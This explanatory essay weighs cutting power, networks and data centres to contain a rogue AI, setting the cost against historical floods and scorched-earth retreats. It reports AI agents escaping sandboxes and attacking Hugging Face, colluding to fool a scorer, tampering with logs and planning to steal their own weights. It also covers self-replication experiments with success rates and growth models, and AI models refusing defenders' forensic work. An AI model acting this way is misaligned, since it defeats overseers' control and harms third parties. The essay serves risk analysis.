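# Shutting Down Our Own Infrastructure to Slow a Rogue AI, and What It Would Cost People

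## The proposal and what a spreading AI needs

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. People usually answer fears about rogue AI by saying we could just turn it off. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". When British officials invited the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut to the Foreign Office, they asked whether we can just unplug AI if it gets too dangerous. Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* is a written version of his reply.

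An AI running on a single machine can be shut off. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) that a local cutoff is probably trivial to make ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one is almost impossible. Even when one company controls the model, shutting it down can take more than unplugging a cable. According to Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an OpenAI engineer shutting down GPT-4 when it was the company's leading model would have had to switch off ChatGPT and several separate services through which other companies' software used the model, across multiple data centres.

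Once copies of the AI are running on many machines with different owners, the developer can stop only those on its own servers. Some of the other owners won't know they have a copy, and some will be in countries that don't cooperate. If nobody can list the copies, nobody can switch them off one by one, and the only option left is to cut off something they all depend on. Denial, in the military sense, means taking away what an opponent depends on. Here that would be processors, electricity or network connections, which hospitals, water companies and banks also need.

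### What an AI needs, and who else needs it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so stopping one running copy leaves the file intact. A model with a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Sending it takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link between data centres and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. A small model of 30 billion numbers, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one high-end gaming card.

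A replica, meaning a working copy on another machine, also needs compute: processors, mainly specialised chips in data centres. Training a leading model takes an enormous concentration of chips, but running one takes far fewer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a rogue system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks, may not need weights or chips of its own. It can run on a modest computer and send requests to a model hosted by a company. In that case, closing the account it uses stops it.

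A server stops computing as soon as it loses power, though the weights stay on its disk. A replica that loses its network connection can keep computing, but it can't copy itself to new machines or do much to the outside world. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that an AI needs data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots to function at global scale, though fewer of these may keep it going in one region. Factories and robots mostly affect how long an AI could last without human help, so an emergency shutdown would target the other three first.

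People also depend on everything a spreading AI needs except its own weights. Cloud data centres that rent out AI chips also run payrolls, hospital records and shop checkouts. Networks carry card payments, emergency calls and the data that engineers use to balance the power grid. Electricity runs water pumps, refrigerators and ventilators in people's homes. It also powers phone masts, so a long power cut disrupts communications too. A city needs nearly all of its supply nearly all of the time, while a replica can keep running if just one place is still supplied.

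### How the internet and the grid deliver

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that pass traffic to one another. Phone companies, cloud providers, universities and others run them separately, so there is no central exchange to switch off. The networks share routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses, or prefixes, that it can deliver to. The neighbours pass the announcement on, adding themselves to the path, and routers choose among the paths they receive. If a network withdraws a prefix, the withdrawal spreads the same way, and within minutes outside machines have no route to those addresses, although machines inside the network can still reach each other. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Blocking a name stops people who type it, but not a program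 that already has the address. Many networks connect to one another through shared equipment in buildings called internet exchange points. Closing one would cut off some small networks and slow others, but large networks usually have private links and can route around it.

Power stations feed high-voltage transmission lines, substations step the voltage down, and local lines carry the power to homes and businesses. A small data centre often shares its local line with the neighbours, so cutting the line cuts their power too. The largest sites tend to have a dedicated substation, and a grid operator can disconnect one by opening its circuit breakers without cutting power to anyone else. The computers may keep running, though, because batteries take over instantly and supply power for some minutes while generators start. The generators then run until their fuel is gone, commonly a day or more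 without a delivery. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept working on backup power.

### The measures, from one program to the whole world

Colgan and colleagues propose six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI. The first is monitoring, followed by revoking the system's passwords, shutting down the model, closing the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Cutting the electricity is last because they consider it the least precise and most disruptive step. The table below sorts the measures by how much each would switch off, and adds measures that reach beyond a single facility.

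| Reach | What people would cut | Who would act | How a copy could survive | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | A running program and its access keys | Developer or cloud provider | It holds keys that nobody knows about | Almost nobody |
| One data centre | Servers, links or power at one site | Site operator | Replicas run elsewhere | That site's customers |
| A cloud region | A provider's whole group of data centres in one area | Cloud provider | Replicas run with other providers or on private machines | Every organisation that hosts there, and its users |
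| A national network | Most internet access in a country, or its links abroad | Telecoms companies, usually under government orders | Local copies keep computing; copies abroad are untouched | Nearly everyone who pays, calls or works online |
| A national grid | Electricity across a country | Grid operators and utilities | Backup generators keep running; copies abroad are untouched | Everyone in the country |
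| The global network | Routes, exchange points and cables worldwide | Thousands of companies and many governments together | Isolated machines keep the weights and may keep computing | Most of the world |

Companies are already building narrow shutdown controls. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios, an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, a division of the software company Salesforce, has a product that can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account and then block the agent's credentials. Such tools work only on accounts and machines that their users control. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described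 to Hall data-centre chips that would stop working unless they received a signal from the authorities every minute. This control could reach much further and spare everyone else's services, but manufacturers would have to build it into the chips before the emergency.

The responses in the middle of the table may rarely be used. Gruetzemacher, who sorts responses into three classes by severity, thinks an incident is unlikely to require restricting just two or three data centres. A system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many, so responders would have to go straight from a local measure that disrupts few people to one that disrupts a great many bystanders.

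### Stopping it and getting rid of it

All of these measures are forms of containment, which stops a rogue AI from spreading or acting but may leave copies of it intact. Neutralisation means removing the AI so that it doesn't return when services are restored. Gruetzemacher treats containment and neutralisation as separate steps because restoring services without neutralising the AI would leave everyone in roughly the same position as before the shutdown. Copies could lie dormant on unchecked machines, and any still running could interfere with the search.

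How much work neutralisation takes depends on what went wrong. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial cases, in which an AI is working against human control, from accidental ones, in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee. In an accidental case, disconnecting the systems from each other may solve most of the problem, much as a trading halt interrupts a market crash. In an adversarial case, a two-day blackout gives people two days to find and delete copies, without the power and networks they would normally use for the search. The one sure method Gruetzemacher gives is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment would almost certainly work too, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage were already close to existential.

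### Why systems become hard to unplug

Sourbut asks what makes any system, with or without motives, hard to switch off, and mostly leaves aside whether an AI would want to resist shutdown. Sourbut names six properties and argues that enough of any one could make a system hard to switch off.

If a system gains power fast enough, people can't react in time even if they are ready to shut it down. Early warning can make up for slow reactions, and quick reactions can make up for a late warning, but neither is enough against a fast system that nobody notices. Sourbut adds a less obvious case in which people see how powerful a system is but don't realise its effects will be harmful, so they have no reason to turn it off. On this account, faster shutdown mechanisms for servers and data centres would help only a little.

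An AI that has spread is also harder to shut down. Software engineers try to remove single points of failure, and they plan for someone disconnecting the power supply. Each additional point of failure is another that responders must find and cut. Sourbut thought that the AI systems of the time could not engineer such robustness themselves, but human designers build it in anyway. Replication makes shutdown much harder, because growth by doubling looks slow at first and then very sudden. If a population of replicas doubled every day, a shutdown that destroyed 99 per cent of them would set it back by less than a week. Sourbut thinks that licensing and monitoring compute might help, but probably not once a replicating system is loose.

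A system may also have defences, such as weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection, and can hold them in reserve as a deterrent. Some defences would be mundane, such as the ability to block a shutdown order. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) counts a route of human control as independent only if the AI systems being controlled cannot alter, block, impersonate or revoke any part of it, including its login system, network route, power supply and staff. A route that sends shutdown orders through software the AI helps to run fails this test.

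Sourbut expected dependence to be the first property to cause problems. Once people rely on a system, removing it hurts them, so they have a reason to resist. Whether "we" can unplug it then depends on who "we" are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how dependence could build up as people hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they still have formal authority over the systems but little real influence. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is easy to build, the incentives are against using it. Shutting down infrastructure would be harder still, because people would lose both the AI services they rely on and everything else that runs on it.

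### The argument that the plug would come too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people would not try to shut down a sufficiently capable AI until it was too late to stop it. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI smarter than people would know it could be shut down and would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it could be running in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights in tests, and have found reasons to dismiss the incident each time.

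The argument holds only if the AI can hide well and is willing to wait. It may not be willing. Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting a newer model to replace it soon might take large risks early. As for hiding, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at those companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made it withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

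That is evidence that escape can still be stopped, but it describes models from early 2026, and METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By August, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026).

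The case for shutting down shared infrastructure depends on an AI that has escaped its developer's control but still needs things people can switch off. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, no shutdown would save anyone from a superintelligent adversary, and a weak system that stays on its developer's servers doesn't call for such a drastic one.

Whether denial makes sense against an AI like that depends on how quickly people can act and how much harm the shutdown does. Denial comes in time if people can detect the system, decide to act and make the cut before a copy establishes itself somewhere the cut doesn't reach. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their analysis, that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order. People lose lives as well as income for as long as the services stay off,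 including the time it takes to neutralise the copies. Each hour of delay gives the system more places to run and pushes responders towards a wider measure, which needs more people to agree, takes longer to carry out and does more harm.

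## How fast AI systems have spread and how soon people noticed

The faster an AI can copy itself to new machines, the more an hour's delay matters. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the most direct measurement of this speed in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent on one server and told it to break into a second server and set up a working copy of a model there. Nobody helped the agent after the first prompt. A run counted as a success only if the copy responded to requests.

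### Palisade's copying experiment

Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a Qwen agent could copy itself. Agents running on Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private, so the researchers gave them a large Qwen model to install instead.

| Model running the agent | What it copied | Runs it refused | Successes in the other runs |
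|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
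| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Counting refusals as failures would lower GPT-5.4's success rate from 33 to 15 per cent and Opus 4.6's from 81 to about 72. Air and colleagues don't think refusals offer much protection, since anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

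Opus 4.6 came nine months after Opus 4 and improved only on the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the second server in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and produced a working copy in 29. The newer model was better at moving a very large file, installing software and getting it to run, which are ordinary system administration tasks.

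The team also tested whether a copy could make another copy. It ran Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, with targets in the United States, Finland and India. The agent copied itself to the first target, that copy attacked the second, and the next copy attacked the third. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the team ended the test. A single chain can't establish a success rate. In laboratory runs with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, success fell from 19 per cent on the first hop to 9 on the second and 6 on the third. The later copies broke in more often than the original had, but then failed more often at the copying stage. Each hop had a different target, so it's hard to say whether the copies were any worse than the original.

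Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested copying without the break-in, by giving agents direct access to the target machine (Pan and colleagues, 2025, summarised by Air and colleagues). Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, although it is older and much smaller than the model that succeeded in 19 per cent of Palisade's. Success rates evidently depend heavily on the set-up, including the software around the model and how much of the job the agent has to do.

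Palisade told its agents to do all this, so its results don't show whether an AI would try it unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, although the success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who put models under pressure at work and gave them access to a cluster of machines. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. A criminal or a government could also instruct an agent to spread, and whoever had to contain it would face the same problem.

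### What the experiment made easy

Palisade's servers were easy targets. Each had one planted weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where real websites rarely keep them. The prompt also named the machine to attack. These conditions are a serious reason not to use the results to forecast break-ins, but they matter less for the gains from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which came from the installation work after a break-in.

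Defenders might notice the copying. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Sending them takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second but more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit home connection, so a slow link would delay each hop. On a fast link, the transfer may not stand out, because companies that run AI models routinely move files this large. Some agents downloaded the weights from a public site, so the machine they started from sent out nothing unusual.

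A copy also needs suitable hardware to run on. Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s, which are high-end data-centre chips, and few servers reachable from the internet have comparable hardware. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers with an exploitable weakness is probably the main obstacle to spreading in the wild, but they didn't test whether an agent could find them. Smaller models reduce this obstacle because they can run on more common hardware. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate on a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it is small enough to run on a top gaming card.

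### From one copy to thousands

Suppose each copy tries to make another every 50 minutes, which fits Palisade's timings. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *p* per round, so one copy becomes an average of (1 + *p*)ⁿ copies after *n* rounds. Twelve hours is 14.4 rounds.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Time for the number to double | Copies after 12 hours, unlimited machines | Copies after 12 hours, 1,000 suitable machines |
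|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 minutes | 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 81% | 58 minutes | 5,100 | 970 |
| 33% | 2 hours | 61 | 58 |
| 6% | 10 hours | 2 | 2 |

The last column assumes that copies pick targets at random from a fixed pool and waste an attempt whenever they hit a machine that already holds a copy. With *N* copies and *K* machines, each round adds *p* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) new ones. The fixed pool barely slows growth at first but almost stops it once most machines hold a copy. When *p* is 81 per cent, copies occupy half of the 1,000 machines after about nine hours; when it is 33 per cent, they take about 20.

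These are averages, and luck matters a lot while there are few copies. With a 33 per cent success rate, there is about a one in seven chance that the first copy is still the only one after five attempts, which take more than four hours. The success rate matters less over longer periods. Even at 6 per cent, one copy would become a million in just over eight days if the machines didn't run out.

The 81 per cent row also goes beyond what Palisade demonstrated. Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen, so the next attacker would be a Qwen copy with a success rate between 6 and 19 per cent. One Opus agent and its Qwen copies, each making one attempt every 50 minutes, would produce about 17 to 44 copies in 12 hours. To reach 5,100 copies, a model as capable as Opus 4.6 would need to obtain its own weights and find thousands of machines able to run them.

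Nobody knows how many machines could run a rogue AI, and the type of machine matters as much as the number. If a model needs data-centre chips, most of the places it could run belong to companies that can check their own equipment and switch it off. If it fits on a gaming card, it could be running on computers in people's homes, which no single company can check or switch off.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

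In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which, unlike Palisade's servers, had people defending them. Published accounts give dates for most of the human responses. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and, to a lesser extent, of GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

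The agents were trying to score well on a test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort was wasted because the real scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

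At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the aim was to deceive the scorer, not the staff. The time people took to notice therefore shows how quickly they reacted to agents that weren't trying to hide from them, and an AI trying to survive would have more reason to hide.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

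| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software service; responders discover that it has been compromised and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents get back onto the internet |
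| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had evidence of the problem 54 days before the alert that led it to stop the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that one team saw the agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but that the significance of this wasn't apparent to the people leading the response on 5 July. It accepts that some early signals could have prompted action sooner.

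Staff responded quickly on 5 July, taking the compromised service offline the same day. They blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents had found another way out. This is a small example of restoring a service without dealing with the AI that had got into it.

### How quickly Hugging Face contained the attack

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server on Saturday 11 July. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. The company gives no hour for detection or containment. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of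 the week, which may mean that the weekend slowed the company down.

The last attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered date from 13 July, so the intrusion probably ended within about two days of that first command. That would be shorter than the median time to detect an intrusion, which Air and colleagues put at 10 days, citing the security company Mandiant. But the defenders weren't solely responsible for the quick end. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified.

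Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

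### How long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents

After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, not knowing that its own agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and staff began stopping the test 5 hours 34 minutes later. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and one of them solved its assigned hacking task three minutes before the shutdown began.

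On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own response to the attack, which led the two companies to realise they might be investigating the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The published accounts disagree on some dates. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* starts the attack at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the compromise of Hugging Face. Both dates can be right, because *Anatomy* includes the agents' earlier activity on another company's platform, which they used as a base. The report from OpenAI dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against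 Hugging Face*, gives 16 July, based on an OpenAI conference talk. Forlini, citing Reuters, says employees saw signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July; OpenAI's report dates the alert to the 19th. These differences change the intervals by at most a couple of days.

OpenAI could stop the models itself because they were running on systems it controlled. Even so, it did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models. It then found another version, which had been handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

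## Scorched-earth retreats and deliberate floods

OpenAI had only its own systems to shut down. The closest precedents for denying an opponent resources that a whole society shares come from war. Retreating governments have burned crops, wrecked railways and flooded farmland in their own countries to keep invaders from using them, a practice called scorched earth. It has helped save some countries, but it has also killed hundreds of thousands of the defenders' own people for a delay that historians still argue about.

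### Holland, 1672

In June 1672, a French army of about 120,000 men overran the eastern provinces of the Dutch Republic. The army needed firm ground for its men and guns to reach Amsterdam and the other cities of Holland, the richest province. On 13 June, the day after the French crossed the Rhine, Holland's government ordered the land along its border flooded. The water only had to be deep enough to hide the ditches between the fields, because troops could not wade across safely without seeing them.

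Berends, Enderink and colleagues (2023), in *Een reflectie op de Oude Hollandse Waterlinie (1672)*, reconstructed the flooding around Amsterdam from city records and a computer model. Officials had agreed to raise the water level in the canals by about 20 centimetres, but the town of Gouda had not opened its sluices, so there was too little fresh water. On 16 June Amsterdam suspended the work, confident that it could let in the sea whenever it had to. The city resumed on 19 June, the day before Naarden, a few hours' march away, fell to the French. Locals had sabotaged a dike, and the first water drained into a lake. The city then relied on sea water, which damages farmland, and by 23 June the fields east of the river Vecht were under water. Flooding the rest of the northern section took until about 11 July, four weeks after the order to flood.

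Gouda's council agreed to let the water in only after the Prince of Orange, who commanded the army, sent an envoy with an ultimatum. The water flooded nearby villages, and on 16 July angry farmers stormed the town hall and took the council hostage. Farther south, farmers drained the flooded fields, according to the local history site Mooi Gorinchem. Amsterdam halted the flooding of one area to keep its gunpowder mills dry.

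The flood kept the French out of most of Holland until the defenders ended it in December 1673, though ice nearly let the French across in the first winter. Soldiers still had to hold the river dikes, which stood above the water and could be used as roads. In those 18 months the Dutch rebuilt their army and gained Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor as allies, and England made peace early in 1674. Farmers lost their harvests and fodder and still had to repair the dikes. There is no reliable count of how many people the water killed or drove out.

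Restoring the land could take far longer than flooding it. During the Dutch revolt against Spain a century earlier, defenders flooded about two-thirds of northern Flanders, and parts stayed underwater for more than 100 years. A researcher quoted in Coastal Care's *Five Centuries of Flooding Events in the SW Netherlands; 1500–2000* warns that strategic flooding can succeed only with a good backup plan and a plan for fast repairs.

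### Russia, 1812

Napoleon crossed into Russia on 24 June 1812 with more than 400,000 men. His wagons carried food for about three weeks, after which the army had to take its food from the land it marched through. The horses needed local grass and grain from the start, because no wagon train could carry enough fodder for them.

Russian troops burned stores as they retreated, and peasants drove off cattle and hid grain, but unevenly, and they left a good deal behind early on. Napoleon lost a large part of his main force before the first great battle. Heat, disease, desertion and bad roads caused much of this loss, and an army that size would have gone hungry in such thinly populated country even if nobody had burned anything.

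Napoleon took 82 days to reach Moscow. Most of the city's roughly 270,000 people had already left, and within days fire destroyed about two-thirds of the buildings. The governor, Fyodor Rostopchin, had sent the fire engines away, and many historians think he also had some of the fires set. Napoleon waited five weeks for a peace offer that never came, while the Russian army rested, trained recruits and rebuilt its cavalry. The Russians then forced him to retreat along the road that both armies had already stripped, where his army suffered some of its worst hunger. Russia had room to retreat, and Napoleon had no way to feed his men except from the land they passed through. As in Holland, nobody has a reliable figure for the civilian dead.

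### The Yellow River, 1938

By early June 1938, Japanese armies had taken Nanjing, China's capital, and were moving west along a railway towards the junction at Zhengzhou. From there a second line ran south to Wuhan, where Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had taken refuge. Japan's mechanised forces needed those railways, and dry ground for their tanks and guns. The historian Micah Muscolino writes in *Yellow River flood, 1938-47* that Nationalist leaders expected Wuhan to fall within days of Zhengzhou, perhaps before the government could get out, and that China would then probably have had to surrender. The leaders decided to break the dikes that held the Yellow River above the surrounding plain.

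The commanders knew that civilians would die. "With the urgent need to save the nation the pain must be endured," they wrote, in a passage quoted in The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023). Breaching the dike took longer than they had expected. Soldiers began on 4 June by dynamiting what turned out to be one of its strongest stretches, and the hole was too small and too high. A second attempt also failed. Chiang telephoned the commanders to make sure they kept going. On 9 June, with the Japanese less than 50 kilometres away, troops using picks and shovels let the river through at Huayuankou, north of Zhengzhou. About a week later, about 90 per cent of its flow was pouring across the plain.

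The flood cut the railway, bogged down vehicles and ended the march on Zhengzhou, although it killed few Japanese soldiers. Japan then sent its forces up the Yangtze, where its navy could support them, and took Wuhan on 25 October. Muscolino reports that some scholars credit the breach with delaying the city's fall by several months. The geologist Steven Dutch, in *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*, thinks the Japanese were "barely even delayed" compared with their original plan. He adds that the water may have helped them by protecting their flank as they regrouped. Wu (2021), in the military history *Battles for the Yangtze*, concludes that China's later artificial floods cancelled out its attempts to improve its land defences along the Yangtze.

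Chiang's government used whatever time it gained to withdraw its armies and move to Chongqing, far up the Yangtze, where it held out for the rest of the war. The breach is easier to defend if its effects after 1938 also count. Flooded land and broken railways made it harder for Japan to push into the north-west, through which Soviet supplies reached China, and Japan never captured Chongqing. But the new capital was also protected by mountains and by how overstretched Japan's forces were, so it is hard to say how much the flood contributed.

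Civilians paid for this over nine years. The table gives the figures that Chinese investigators published in 1948, as reported by Muscolino.

| Province | Deaths | Share of population | People displaced | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henan | 325,589 | 4.8% | 1,172,639 | 17.3% |
| Anhui | 407,514 | 4.5% | 2,536,315 | 28.0% |
| Jiangsu | 160,200 | 4.5% | 202,400 | 5.7% |
| Total | 893,303 | 4.6% | 3,911,354 | 20.1% |

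The exact numbers are more precise than wartime records can support. Anhui and Jiangsu have the same death rate, although the flood displaced five times as large a share of Anhui's people, so the rate looks more like an assumption than a count. Critics have questioned the Anhui figure in particular. Steven Dutch cites an official total of 844,000, and *Between War and Water* (Edgerton-Tarpley, 2016) gives more than 800,000. Two Chinese researchers, Wang Zhibin and Bi Chunfu, put the deaths at 400,000 to 500,000. World's Water's *China floods Yellow River to defend from Japan* lists estimates from "tens of thousands" to a million. Other estimates put the number of people who drowned at the time at 30,000 to 89,000, and the lowest totals may count only those deaths.

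Hunger and disease killed most of the flood's victims. The water arrived at harvest time, just before the summer rains, and covered about 13,000 square kilometres of farmland. Mud-brick houses dissolved, wells became unsafe and silt buried the fields. Post-war estimates suggest that more than a quarter of the people in two Henan counties died. Famine struck the province again in 1942 and 1943, killing between 700,000 and three million people. Drought, locusts and army requisitions also helped cause that famine, so adding its deaths to the flood's would overstate the death toll from the breach.

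If the breach accounted for the whole four and a half months before Wuhan fell, the 400,000 to 893,000 deaths work out to between 2,900 and 6,500 civilians killed for each day gained. If the true delay was a few weeks, the number killed per day gained was several times higher.

Secrecy made the losses worse. Officials warned only the people living closest to the dike, because a public warning might have led the Japanese to advance faster. The water moved about 16 kilometres a day, so many people farther away could have escaped with food and animals if they had known it was coming. After the breach, the government blamed Japanese bombing and staged an attack on the dikes for the cameras.

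The Nationalists also could not turn the river back once the flood had served its purpose. Between 1938 and 1945, the dikes along its new course broke dozens of times. Engineers did not close the breach until March 1947, with United Nations help and up to 350,000 workers at a time. By then refugees and farmers had settled in the dry riverbed, and they objected to losing their homes when the river returned.

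### The Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Its armies brought fuel and ammunition but planned to eat Soviet food, and Germany wanted Ukraine's grain, coal and metal ores for the longer war. The armies also needed trains, but Soviet tracks were wider than German ones. Unless they captured enough Soviet engines and wagons, they had to convert the lines before their own trains could run.

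On 29 June, a day after Minsk fell, Soviet leaders gave the general order to remove or destroy everything useful. The order came too late in the western borderlands, where the Germans captured large stocks. Farther east, railway workers got most of the rolling stock away, and engineers flooded coal mines in the Donbas, from which Germany later extracted only a small fraction of the pre-war output. On 18 August, Soviet troops blew up the Dnieper dam at Zaporizhzhia. Estimates of the flood's death toll range from a few thousand to 100,000, and none is based on a count.

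The Soviets also evacuated much of the industry they wanted to keep from the Germans, which let them go on using it. By the official count, they shipped 1,523 industrial enterprises east between July and November 1941, mostly to the Urals, Siberia, the Volga region and Central Asia. Estimates of how many people they evacuated in 1941 and 1942 range from about 10 million to 17 million. Arms production fell while the machines were on trains or standing in unfinished buildings, but in 1942 the country made more tanks and aircraft than Germany.

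Five and a half months passed between the invasion and the Soviet counter-attack outside Moscow. Fighting, distance, mud and cold all contributed to that delay, and nobody can say how much of it the demolitions caused. It is just as hard to say how many deaths they caused. In November, Stalin ordered troops to burn villages up to 60 kilometres behind the German front line, which left some Soviet citizens homeless in winter. Russian official estimates put deaths from hunger and disease under the occupation at about four million. The Germans had planned to take the food and let people starve, so many of those people would have died whatever the retreating army destroyed.

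### Hitler's demolition order of 1945

On 19 March 1945, with the war nearly lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies inside Germany that the Allies might use. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had just sent him a memorandum arguing that the leadership had no right to destroy what the population would need to survive. By Speer's account, Hitler answered that if Germany lost the war, there was no need to preserve even the basics of life for its people.

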